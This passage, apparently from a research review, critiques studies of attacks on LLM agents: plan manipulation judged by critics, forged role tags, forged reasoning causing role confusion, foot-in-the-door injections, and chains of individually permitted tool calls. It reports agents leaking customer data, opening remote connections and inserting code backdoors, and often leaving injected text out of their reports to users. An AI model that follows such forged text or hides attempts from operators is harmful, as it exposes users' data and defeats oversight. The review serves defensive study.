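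StepShift doesn't depend on the critic, and it ranks the models very differently. Attacks raised GPT-5's StepShift by 0.20 over its normal variation, the smallest rise among the five models whose plans changed. Llama-3.3-70B's rose by 0.53. StepShift is a poor measure of harm, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 is the safer planner, but it weakens the claim that PlanFlip found GPT-5 to be the most vulnerable.

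It is also unclear what StepShift measured. The priority inversion attack is meant to add one step to the front of the plan, which in a five-step plan would be an edit distance of 0.17. The reported values are between 0.56 and 0.75 for every model in the table except DeepSeek-R1. Either the planners also rewrote the rest of the plan, or the software compared the two plans position by position.

Wang also concludes that concrete tasks are harder to attack than vague ones. As evidence, the text reports that travel planning has the lowest attack success rate on Qwen-Plus, at 44 percent. But in the detailed results for Qwen-Plus, travel averages 49 percent and the medical task is lowest at 41 percent. On GPT-5, travel has the highest rate of the four tasks, at 96 percent.

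Wang also ran the pipeline without a critic and reports that success rose to 100 percent for all nine models, but later contradicts this by reporting only 15 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on two of the attacks in the same condition. Without a critic there is no verdict to count, so success must have meant something else in these runs, perhaps that nothing stopped the plan. Wang takes GPT-4o's drop from 100 percent without a critic to 4 percent with one as a sign that the critic filters attacks. By the paper's own definition, however, 4 percent means that the critic let 96 percent of attacked plans through.

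### Critics that share the planner's model

The critics in the GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B pipelines flagged almost nothing, although the attacks changed the plans a lot. Wang attributes this to the planner and critic being the same model, so text that misleads one also misleads the other. If this is right, a critic is nearly useless as a safety check in any agent that uses one model for every role.

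To check that the altered plans were worse, Wang had two other models score, from 0 to 1, how well the plans matched the user's goal. Harmless plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B. This is decent evidence that the critics missed something, although most of each plan apparently still served the user.

One of the two judges was Llama-3.3-70B, even though the paper says that neither judge shared a model with the pipelines under attack. That makes the judging less independent. Both judges gave the attacked plans lower scores, and their scores were closely correlated (0.94). Llama-3.3-70B therefore detected problems in its own plans as a judge but not as the critic, which counts against Wang's explanation.

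The comparison of defences has the same problem. Wang writes that self-critique, in which a model reviews its own plan, detected nothing for these two models, but the accompanying table shows Llama-3.3-70B detecting 100 percent of goal substitutions, 85 percent of priority inversions, 40 percent of context pollution attacks and 30 percent of role confusion attacks. In six of the nine pipelines, a critic that used the same model as the planner also flagged a substantial share of the attacks.

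A shared model may still weaken a critic, but these results suggest that the critic's instructions and inputs matter at least as much. PlanFlip's critic received the goal, the plan and the executor's outputs, while the judges received only the goal and the plan. Plausible outputs from a bad plan may have made the critic less likely to object.

### Two defences and a suspicious result

GoalAnchorCheck uses the pipeline's own model to score how well each step matches the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score falls below 0.4. CrossAgentConsensus uses a model from another family to write a new plan for the same goal, without giving it the injected text. It flags the original plan if the normalised edit distance between the two plans exceeds 0.4.

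GoalAnchorCheck flagged 84 to 95 percent of attacked GPT-5 plans, depending on the attack, but only 2 to 23 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's. CrossAgentConsensus flagged 80 to 100 percent of attacked Llama-3.3-70B plans and every attacked run of DeepSeek-R1.

That last result is a concern for anyone who wants to use the defence, because DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans were identical to its harmless ones (StepShift was zero). CrossAgentConsensus checks only the plan and the goal, so if it flags all the attacked plans, it would presumably flag the harmless ones too. Wang counts the flags on attacked plans as detections and gives no false-positive rate for either defence.

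DeepSeek-R1's zeros may have occurred because the software failed to read the model's output and recorded an empty plan each time. Planners normally vary a little between runs, and Wang's planner settings allowed some randomness, but DeepSeek-R1 shows no variation on any task, with or without an attack. Empty plans would all match each other, give the critic nothing to object to, and differ completely from any reference plan. This explanation fits all the published figures for the full pipeline, but it is a guess. The paper doesn't explain how the software turned a model's answer into a list of steps, so a reader can't rule it out. Until someone does, PlanFlip is weak evidence that written reasoning protects a planner.

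The threshold of 0.4 could also miss attacks and still raise plenty of false alarms. If the reference plan matched the original five steps, an attacker could add three more and stay below the threshold (3/8 = 0.375), so a single added step that leaks data could go unnoticed. GPT-5's harmless plans already differ by 0.35 on average, and plans from two different model families probably differ by more.

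Wang writes that the two defences together beat three simpler checks in 15 of 16 comparisons. The published table shows them winning 11, including the four with DeepSeek-R1. In the other five, they tie with a simpler check twice and lose three times.

### When the attacker can write to the plan

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), a later study of different agent designs by the same researcher, gives the attacker much more power. The attacker writes a malicious step directly into the agent's plan, and if the agent revises the plan, the attack puts the step back. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then read the final plan, and the attack counts as successful if both models agree that the plan achieves the attacker's goal.

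ReAct agents failed this test in 50 percent of runs. Reflexion agents, which criticise and rewrite their plans, failed in 64 percent, and Tree of Thoughts agents, which compare several candidate plans, failed in 65 percent. Wang attributes the difference to ReAct's written thoughts. But each figure comes from only about 50 runs, and the confidence intervals for ReAct (37 to 63 percent) and Reflexion (51 to 78 percent) overlap, so the study doesn't establish that ReAct is safer.

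When the attacker could only put text in a tool's results, the success rate dropped to 1.8 percent (2 of 110 runs). On tasks from AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection, the success rate was 12.3 percent.

The results for goal substitution also differ between the two studies, largely because they defined success differently. It was the most successful attack in PlanFlip, with rates of 90 percent for GPT-5 and 97 percent for Qwen-Plus, but it succeeded 4.2 percent of the time in the later study. PlanFlip counted an attack as successful if a critic noticed it, and a critic usually notices when the whole goal is replaced. The later study measured whether the attacker's goal survived in the final plan. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) found something similar for plans corrupted through stored memory, where crude additions usually failed and plausible ones did better.

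Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker controls. Write access to the plan is a strong assumption, because an outsider who can only publish a web page doesn't have it, though someone who has tampered with the agent's software might. PlanFlip's attacker is weaker but still has an advantage over an ordinary outsider. Wang describes the forged texts as tool results or retrieved documents, but the experiment put them in the same message as the user's request. A model that gives user messages more authority than tool results would be more likely to trust them there. The 1.8 percent figure comes closest to what an outsider could achieve with a fixed set of texts.

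Injections succeed much more often when an outside attacker can revise the text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks and found that the original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of them. When the attacker could adapt the text over up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent. The rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49 to 65.23 percent. These attacks target web agents in general rather than planners, and many only had to change the agent's answer. For goals that required changing something in an application, the rate against GPT-5.5 was 28.52 percent. Still, these results are a reason not to rely on the loop study's low figure for tool results when attackers can try more than once.

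### What happens after a critic objects

Wang inspected two widely used agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangChain, and found that neither stops by default when a critic raises a safety concern. Both pass the critic's comments into the next round. When Wang made every flag stop the run, attack success rates on five commercial models fell from 26–58 percent to 0–2 percent. Only 4 of 250 harmless runs stopped by mistake, in each case because the plan contained cautious wording such as a reminder to check permissions.

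Wang expresses this as a lower bound on the attack success rate, 1 − p_d × p_e, where p_d is the chance that the critic detects the attack and p_e is the chance that the program then stops. Wang estimates p_d at 0.71 and says that p_e is close to zero by default, which would put the success rate near 100 percent. The measured rate was 48.3 percent, which fits the bound only if p_e is at least 0.73. The formula assumes that every attack succeeds unless the program stops it, which seems to be wrong, because planners may drop a malicious step for other reasons.

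To stop on a flag, the software must also be able to read it. Grok-4 still had a success rate of 47.3 percent on AgentDojo tasks with this protection on. Wang attributes this mainly to verdicts the software couldn't interpret. DeepSeek-R1's zeros in PlanFlip could have a similar cause.

The later study also contradicts PlanFlip's claim that using a second model is a prerequisite for security. A critic model from another company let 10.3 percent of attacks through, while models checking their own plans let through 4.5 percent. Wang now argues that safety training gives models from different companies the same blind spots.

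The breakdown by model suggests that, in this test, which model checked the plan mattered more than whether the same model had written it. GPT-5.5 let no attacks through when it checked its own plans or those written by Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 let through 14.8 percent of attacks on its own plans and 33.3 percent of those on GPT-5.5's. The samples are small, at roughly 30 runs each.

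The best defence in the later study compared the plan with a clean version and let through 1.1 percent of attacks, but an attacker who generated eight versions of the malicious step got past it 55 to 61 percent of the time. Like PlanFlip's CrossAgentConsensus, this defence compares the suspect plan with one the attacker hasn't touched, whereas a second critic, even one from another company, still has to read the attacker's text.

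### Experiments that measure the damage

PlanFlip and the loop study both evaluate plans by reading them, so their results show what Baek and colleagues call agent compromise rather than system impact. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots controlled by language models. An attack can change the robot's plan and still fail, for example because the robot can't physically carry out a step.

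In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a planner and an executor for banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and checked whether attacks led to the intended harmful action or leaked private data. Injections at the planner's input succeeded more often than injections into the instructions it passed to the executor. This supports the claim that the planner is the more valuable target, and is better evidence than PlanFlip's. Model combinations that did better on ordinary tasks also tended to be easier to attack, so Wang's claim about capability may be right even though GPT-5's score doesn't show it. However, Dong and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter internal messages or system prompts, which most outsiders can't do.

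Some agents revise their plans during a run, which gives an attacker more chances to influence them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes attacks on the information that agents use to coordinate, such as reports on which step has finished or failed. The paper reports that these attacks work even where ordinary injections fail against the same models. *Kaer* (2026) sets out a way to test this kind of attack by replacing one file-reading agent with a malicious one and keeping everything else the same. Each task is run five times with and without the replacement to allow for normal variation between plans.

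*Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the most realistic attacker. Many systems let a company add specialist agents from outside suppliers, and the planner reads a short description of each one before assigning work. Yu and colleagues changed only one description. They write the plan as π = (S, E, g, U), where S is the set of subtasks, E the dependencies between them, g the assignment of subtasks to agents, and U the instructions for each subtask. A misleading description can corrupt any of these, even if the planner never gives that agent any work.

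On GAIA, a set of test tasks for general assistants, the most damaging description cut the share of tasks completed from 84.31 to 37.25 percent. Others more than doubled the running time or the amount of text the models processed. The user's goal stayed the same, and the honest agents carried out a bad plan. These are the worst results from eight strategies, so a typical attack would do less damage. They also show only sabotage, and making an agent fail is easier than making it transfer money to a chosen account. But the effect held across two systems and six planner models, and measuring it didn't depend on a critic's opinion.

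Such a description would also be hard to spot. Yu and colleagues examined 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces and found that at least 23.35 percent contained material beyond what planning requires, including sweeping claims about the agent's abilities and remarks addressed to the planner. A filter that removed this material before the descriptions reached the planner restored performance to near normal.

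## Experiments that imitate the agent's own reasoning

A language model reads its own reasoning in the same sequence of text as instructions, requests and tool results, and only role tags separate them. The model should use tool results as information without obeying them. But it should continue from its own reasoning and act on the conclusions, because reasoning would be useless if the model questioned every line.

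The model keeps no separate record of which words it wrote, so it can recognise its own reasoning only by the tags, position and style of the text. Thought injection exploits this. For example, an attacker might add a paragraph to the forged maintenance note that imitates the agent's reasoning and concludes that the agent has already checked the new traffic and found it safe. If the model treats the paragraph as its own reasoning, it may skip the check.

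*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that most attacks in the literature target the stages where an agent reasons and chooses an action.

### A harmless request first

An attacker can influence an agent's reasoning without forging any of it. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) took 510 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results. Each attack aims at one harmful action, such as transferring money. The researchers added a harmless request, such as a simple sum, to the hidden text and called this a foot-in-the-door attack, after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small favour are more likely to agree to a large one.

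They also ran a diagnostic test in which they wrote a thought directly into the agent's own reasoning. They called this "thought injection", but it gives the experimenter an access that an outsider with a web page doesn't have. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

| Condition | Mixtral | Llama-3.1 | Llama-3 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary injection | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 |
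| With a harmless sum, calculator available | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 |
| With a harmless sum, no calculator available | 49.3 | 78.9 | 59.0 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary injection, harmful thought written in | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| Harmless sum and harmful thought written in | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 |

The harmless request made a large difference when the agent had the tool for it, and this held for all eight tools tested. Among missing tools, the calculator showed the strongest effect. Averaged over eight missing tools, the success rate rose only from 41.9 to 47.0 percent, and it fell slightly on both Llama models.

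These rates exclude runs with unusable output, so they understate the effect. When the researchers added a harmless request, the share of usable outputs from Llama-3.1 rose from 51.2 percent to an average of 88.8 percent. If every run were counted, the success rate would have risen from about 36 to about 81 percent.

Nakash and colleagues conclude that a ReAct agent does most of its safety checking while writing a thought and rarely reconsiders an action once the thought contains it. Some agents even wrote down their doubts and then carried out the harmful action. The conclusion fits Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini well, but on the two Llama models, inserting the harmful thought had less effect than adding a harmless sum.

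The researchers also inserted a thought that mentioned only the harmless request. This raised the average success rate from 81.8 to 93.0 percent on the 510 attacks, but lowered it from 80.2 to 76.2 percent on another 544 attacks that aimed to steal data. Because these results are mixed, the explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect is less well established than the effect itself.

### Forged role tags

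In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) forged the role tags that mark a developer's or user's message and placed them in a tool result, so that the instruction after them looked like a new message from someone with more authority. Across six open-weight models, the average success rate rose from 15.1 to 45.9 percent on InjecAgent and from 5.2 to 32.1 percent on AgentDojo. A version that forged a whole conversation, in which a fake user persuades a fake assistant to agree, reached 52.3 percent on InjecAgent.

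Most of this attack imitates the developer and the user. The variant closest to thought injection also forged reasoning tags, which only three of the models have, and put a single word of agreement inside them. This raised the success rate by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 2.8 points in the other. Forging the developer's and user's tags had already added 14 to 57 points on the same three models.

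Deleting exact role tags from tool results before the model reads them would not reliably stop the attack. When Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in their forged tags, enough to get past such a filter, the attack still succeeded more often than an ordinary injection on all three models they tested. Attackers don't always need the target model's own tags. Tags copied from Qwen-3 raised the average success rate against three closed models on AgentDojo from 7.6 to 23.5 percent. But five of the seven tag formats tested made the attack less successful against one of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

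### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs the reasoning tags. They had another model write a short piece of reasoning in the target's style, ending with the conclusion that a forbidden request was allowed, and put it in an ordinary user message without the tags. On 313 harmful chat requests, six OpenAI models complied 0 to 4 percent of the time without the forged reasoning. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80 percent of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied 17 to 52 percent of the time.

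The attack also worked on agents. The hidden web-page command had mostly failed on its own. When the researchers added a paragraph of forged reasoning to it, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. The judge counted any attempt to send the secret file as a success, even if the upload failed. In one published run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed but still tried to upload them.

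To test whether the models found the forged arguments convincing or treated them as their own, Ye and colleagues replaced the arguments with absurd ones, such as that a request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt. The chat attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent with plausible arguments. When a model reworded the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Any loss of persuasiveness from the rewording can't explain much of this fall if absurd arguments work about as well as plausible ones.

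Small features of style mattered. Replacing the phrase "The user", which often opens a model's reasoning, cut the success rate from 61 to 42 percent. Turning the clipped sentences into normal ones cut it to 26 percent. (The paper attributes these figures to gpt-oss-20b, although it elsewhere gives that model a rate above 80 percent, so the relative changes are more reliable than the rates.)

Ye and colleagues then used their role classifiers to estimate how strongly each text registered as reasoning. Forged reasoning scored 79 percent on average, compared with 68 percent for the model's real reasoning and 29 percent for the reworded forgeries. They use the term "role confusion" for this failure, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

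The score also predicted whether an attack would succeed. Attacks in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9 percent of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group succeeded 90 percent of the time. Part of this difference comes from pooling styled and reworded forgeries, which already differed widely in success, so the rewording test is stronger evidence that style causes the failure.

### Customer records and reasoning tags

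In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding reasoning tags to forged reasoning makes a difference, using two studies of open-weight models. If only style mattered, the tags should have little effect.

In one study, the developer's instructions contained 150 customer records from a fictional financial company and rules against sharing personal data. A malicious user sent one message containing a short forged thought, followed by a request for the data. All three models refused such requests when there was no forged thought. The study tested models rather than agents, since it involved no tools or further messages.

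The 100 forged thoughts were of three types: claims of trust or authority, exploits of the structure of a model's reasoning, and fake records of earlier authorisation. The researchers ran each one ten times on each model, with and without reasoning tags, for a total of 6,000 trials. They counted a trial as a success if any complete protected value, such as an account number, appeared anywhere in the output.

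| Model | With tags | Without tags | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

The tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, helped a little on Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear effect on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Most of the rise on GLM-5.3-Flash came from thoughts that exploited the structure of reasoning, which went from 1.2 to 17.5 percent.

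Of the 629 runs that leaked data, 67.7 percent leaked it only in the final answer, 20.8 percent only in the reasoning and 11.4 percent in both. Some models wrote that they were probably under attack and still copied protected data into their reasoning. Whether a leak in the reasoning harms anyone depends on who can read it. If the company hides the reasoning from users, the share of runs that leak data to the attacker falls from about 10.5 to 8.3 percent, though the data may still end up in stored execution traces.

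Illendula and colleagues warn that stripping tags can move leaks into the reasoning instead of preventing them. Their figures support this for only one of the two models they cite. Without tags, the number of runs that leaked only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B but fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash. Stripping tags still reduced the total number of leaks on both models.

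### An agent in an isolated network

The other study tested agents with real tools on a small isolated network of three machines: one for the agent, one for the attacker's listening service and one for the company's code. The researchers gave a ReAct agent a business document to summarise and hid the attack inside it. In one task, the attacker wanted the agent to open a remote connection through which the listening service could read secret files. In the other, the attacker wanted it to copy a code project, insert a backdoor and upload the altered version.

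The researchers wrote the hidden text in three versions. The ordinary version set out the task step by step as a security exercise. The second imitated the target model's own reasoning. To produce it, they openly gave the model the ordinary version, asked it to do everything in it, and copied the resulting reasoning. The third used the other model's reasoning about the same task. They ran each version 50 times for each combination of two tasks, two target models, and tags on or off, for a total of 1,200 runs. They read every transcript and counted only attacks that reached the final aim. They also recorded whether the agent's answer to the user mentioned the hidden text.

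In the table, "unreported" is the percentage of runs, successful or not, in which the agent's answer left it out.

| Target | Hidden text | Tags | Connection: success | Connection: unreported | Code: success | Code: unreported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | Yes | 42 | 71 | 50 | 68 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | No | 8 | 65 | 10 | 40 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | Yes | 20 | 80 | 14 | 77 |
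| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | No | 6 | 91 | 2 | 84 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary instruction | Yes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Ordinary instruction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | Yes | 16 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | No | 2 | 98 | 0 | 90 |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | Yes | 0 | 92 | 2 | 86 |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | No | 0 | 22 | 0 | 42 |
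| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary instruction | Yes | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary instruction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When MiniMax-M2.5 read its own reasoning inside reasoning tags, it did serious damage in 42 percent of runs on the connection task and 50 percent on the code task. With 50 runs per condition, the true rates could plausibly be between about 29 and 56 percent for the connection task and 37 and 63 percent for the code task. GLM-5.2 was much harder to attack. Using its own reasoning inside tags worked in 16 percent of runs on the connection task and never on the code task.

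These results qualify Ye's account of role confusion. The style clearly mattered, since the ordinary instruction failed even inside reasoning tags. But removing the tags cut the success rate on MiniMax-M2.5 to about a fifth, which shouldn't happen if models ignore tags whenever the style conflicts with them. For this model, the attack needed both the style and the tags to succeed often.

Reporting followed a different pattern from success. The agents almost always told the user about an ordinary instruction and usually said nothing about forged reasoning. GLM-5.2 never mentioned its own tagged reasoning on the connection task, even though it resisted the attack in 84 percent of those runs. An operator who relied on the agent's summary would miss most failed attempts as well as successful ones. (Some of the percentages, such as 71, can't come from exactly 50 runs, so the count must leave a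 few runs out.)

Illendula and colleagues say that the tags also suppress reporting. This is true of text in MiniMax's style, which the agents reported more often without tags in all four comparisons. For text in GLM's style, removing the tags made little difference on GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.5 reported the text slightly less often without them.

The most important of the study's three main limits is that the imitation included the target's plan as well as its style, because the researchers copied it from the target's own attempt at the task. A model may follow a plan more readily if it would have written the same one. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Testing a version that kept the plan but put it in ordinary prose, as in Ye's rewording test, would help separate the effect of the plan from that of the style.

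The comparison also used only one ordinary wording for each task. The two texts had no successes in 400 runs, which shows that they don't work on these two models, but other ordinary injections might. An attacker could write many of them, and a hidden "security exercise" may look unusually suspicious in a business document.

Finally, both models are open-weight, so an attacker can run a copy, collect its reasoning and learn its exact tags. This is harder but not impossible with a closed model whose developer hides the raw reasoning. Ye and colleagues got reasoning samples from such models by writing prompts that made the reasoning appear in the visible answer, and they found that several model families reason in similar styles.

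### Whether reasoning protects an agent

Some evidence suggests that models are harder to attack when they reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning. The attack success rate fell towards zero in many of their tests, though they also report important exceptions.

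Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in open-weight models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 75 percent when the limit was 16,000. They attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave a model more chance to notice and apply this rule. It made little difference to how the models handled openly harmful requests.

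Longer reasoning also gives harmful content more chances to appear in the reasoning itself. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is:

Pr ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this gives about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. Real models don't necessarily behave this way, because a model that has rejected an injection may be less likely to repeat it afterward. But Wu and colleagues found that one model's resistance to injections, measured only in its reasoning, fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as the reasoning grew longer. Harmful text in the reasoning is not itself a harmful action, and it matters most when an attacker can read the reasoning or when the model can call tools while reasoning.

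For agents, the effect of reasoning on attack success varies between models. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents against ordinary AgentDojo injections with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 models but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To find out when an agent decides to follow an injection, they replayed runs up to the point where it read the hidden text, then let it continue several times from there. They measured how far that starting point, s, settled the outcome:

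V = Var_s[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent follows the injection from s, and ȳ is the overall rate. V is 1 if the agent always follows the injection from half of the starting points and never from the rest, and 0 if it follows the injection half the time from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so more of the decision happened after the agent had read the injection when reasoning was on. On banking tasks, the first 30 percent of the reasoning settled about a third of what was still undecided, and the first 70 percent settled about three-fifths. An agent can change course while it reasons, either toward following the injection or away from it.

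Asking an agent to check itself doesn't reliably help. When Nakash and colleagues told their agents to reflect on safety after each thought, the success rate of the foot-in-the-door attack fell by less than five percentage points on three models and rose by almost three on the fourth.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. It reports that extra reasoning adds most to the robustness of models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. That would fit the poor resistance Ye and colleagues found, because forged reasoning was a new attack when they tested it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust.

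Reasoning can therefore help a model apply a clear rule against a familiar attack, but it isn't a dependable defence for an agent, especially when the attacker's text passes for the model's own reasoning. All the models in Ye's attack tests ran at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI had trained three of them to reason about safety rules before answering, yet those three were among the easiest to fool in the chat tests. PlanFlip's zeros for DeepSeek-R1 may be a software fault, and the loop study's comparison of ReAct with other designs was small, so neither result is strong enough to change this conclusion.

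Neither Ye nor Illendula varied how long the models reasoned while keeping the forged-reasoning attack the same. Longer reasoning might give a model more chance to notice the forgery, or only more time to build on it.

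## Experiments on harmful sequences and endless loops

Forged plans and forged reasoning put false content into the execution trace, where a defender may find it. In other attacks, the trace contains nothing false, every request sounds reasonable and the agent has permission for every action, but the run as a whole leaks a record, destroys a file or wastes the operator's money.

### Three permitted steps

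Suppose a company's personnel agent arranges cover for absent staff. It has permission to read employee records, because it needs the dates of each absence, to write summaries in the team's planning file, and to share that file with an outside staffing agency every Monday. If someone asks the agent to read an employee's record, add a summary to the planning file with the reason for the absence, and send the agency this week's file, the agency receives the employee's diagnosis.

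An ordinary permission check examines one action at a time. If the actions are a_1, a_2 and a_3, the whole run goes ahead when

allow(a_1) ∧ allow(a_2) ∧ allow(a_3)

is true, where ∧ means "and". All three parts are true here. At the third step, the check has only the name of a planning file and an approved recipient to go on. To refuse, it would need to know that the file now contains text from a medical record. Chu calls such attacks emergent, because authorised actions cause the harm only in combination.

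There are too many combinations of tool calls for the company to write a rule for each. An agent with 20 tools needs 20 permissions, but it can call those tools in 8,000 three-step sequences (20³) and 64 million six-step ones. Nearly all of these are harmless, and a blanket ban on sharing anything after reading a record would stop the agent from doing its job. An honest manager could also make the same three requests by mistake, and the trace would look identical.

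### Tool chains that end in harm

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) automated the search for harmful sequences of tool calls. A language model planned a chain of two to six calls, and a second component ran each one in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. Another model wrote ordinary-sounding user requests that would lead the agent to make those calls. In one example, the agent compresses an important document to save space, deletes the original as a duplicate and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

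The attacker in this study is a malicious user, or someone who has taken over a user's account, and does not plant text for the agent to find. In the main tests, the attacker knew the agent's tools, its data and the starting state of the environment. Li and colleagues built 483 test cases in areas such as banking, travel and office work, and ran them on eight models, including GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had fully achieved the harmful goal.

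The average success rate within three attempts was 91.2 percent. Seven of the eight models exceeded 90 percent, and Magistral-Small reached 77.8 percent. Li and colleagues attribute Magistral-Small's lower score to a lack of ability rather than caution, since it rarely refused.

The 91.2 percent figure measures how often the agents took the last step of a chain, not how often they carried out a whole chain. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier part of each conversation, including the agent's side, so the agent saw a history in which it had apparently completed every step but the last. They argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example where the agent's software accepts old message logs. An attacker who couldn't would have to get the agent to take every step, and the chance of success would fall with each one. An agent that went along with each step 95 percent of the time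 would complete only about 74 percent of six-step chains.

It is also unclear how much the attacks depended on the sequence. The paper's summary describes every call as harmless in isolation, but the method requires this only of the calls before the last. When Li and colleagues made a single request for the final goal, with no history before it, the attack still succeeded in 72.8 percent of 390 cases, compared with 95.1 percent for the full version. So about three-quarters of the successes might not have needed the earlier steps. Some of the remaining difference may come from persistence, because the single request got one attempt and the full attack got up to three. (Over all 483 cases, the extra attempts raised GPT-4.1's rate from 87.4 to 93.4 percent.)

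The study measured whether models refuse, but did not test whether a company's access rules would have stopped them. The argument that rules on single actions would miss these chains is sound, as the personnel example shows, but it is not a finding of the study.

### Splitting up a harmful goal

Another approach starts with an openly harmful task and divides it into smaller requests. Li and colleagues compared their attack with one such method, MT-AgentRisk, which plans the pieces from the tools' documentation without trying them out. MT-AgentRisk succeeded in 53.2 percent of cases, and 27.4 percent of its requests still looked harmful to the judge. X-Teaming, a chatbot method that Li and colleagues adapted to agents, succeeded in 61.5 percent.

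Both figures are lower than the 72.8 percent for STAC's single request, which wasn't split up. Splitting a goal apparently doesn't guarantee success, and it may matter more whether the attacker has picked a goal that sounds routine and checked that the tool calls work. The comparison is rough, though, because X-Teaming had a different judge and could make only one tool call per turn. The MT-AgentRisk result also seems to come from 124 sequences, although the paper elsewhere presents it as a comparison over the same 390 cases.

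Li and colleagues list several 2026 studies of the same mechanism in programming tasks, marketplaces for agent skills, and systems where a planner divides the work. Attackers have also split up their tasks in at least one real espionage campaign.

Success was much lower when the attacker knew less. In a test with a real file server and web browser, the attacker could see only the tools' descriptions and had to discover everything else by using them. Against GPT-4.1, prepared chains succeeded in 35.5 percent of tasks, and attacks improvised from the goal alone in 12.5 percent. There were only 32 matched tasks, so these rates represent roughly 11 and 4 successes. The 35.5 percent is probably a better guide than 91.2 percent to what a stranger with an account could do, though it comes from one model and two kinds of tool.

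### Defences written into the agent's instructions

Li and colleagues tried several defences that work by adding text to the agent's instructions. The table gives the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 for the most effective ones:

| Added instructions | After one attempt | After up to three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user seems to want overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
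| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped a lot at first, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker tried again. Asking the agent to summarise the user's overall intent made little difference, even though it addresses harmful sequences most directly. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, so the small gaps between defences may be due to chance.

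When the attacking model received the exact text of the defence and instructions to get around it, its final success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that it had replaced its believable conversation with strange framings, such as hypothetical scenarios, which the agent treated as suspicious. They take this as a sign that the attack's strength comes from the sequence, but it may equally show that GPT-4.1, which played the attacker, used the information badly. A person who knew the defence could have kept the original approach.

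The study did not test asking the user to confirm destructive actions, or a separate monitor that reads whole runs. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### What a long run costs

An attacker can also do harm with steps that achieve nothing, if there are enough of them. An agent that rereads its whole context on every turn pays for its early steps again and again. If each turn adds c tokens, turn k processes ck tokens, and a run of n turns processes

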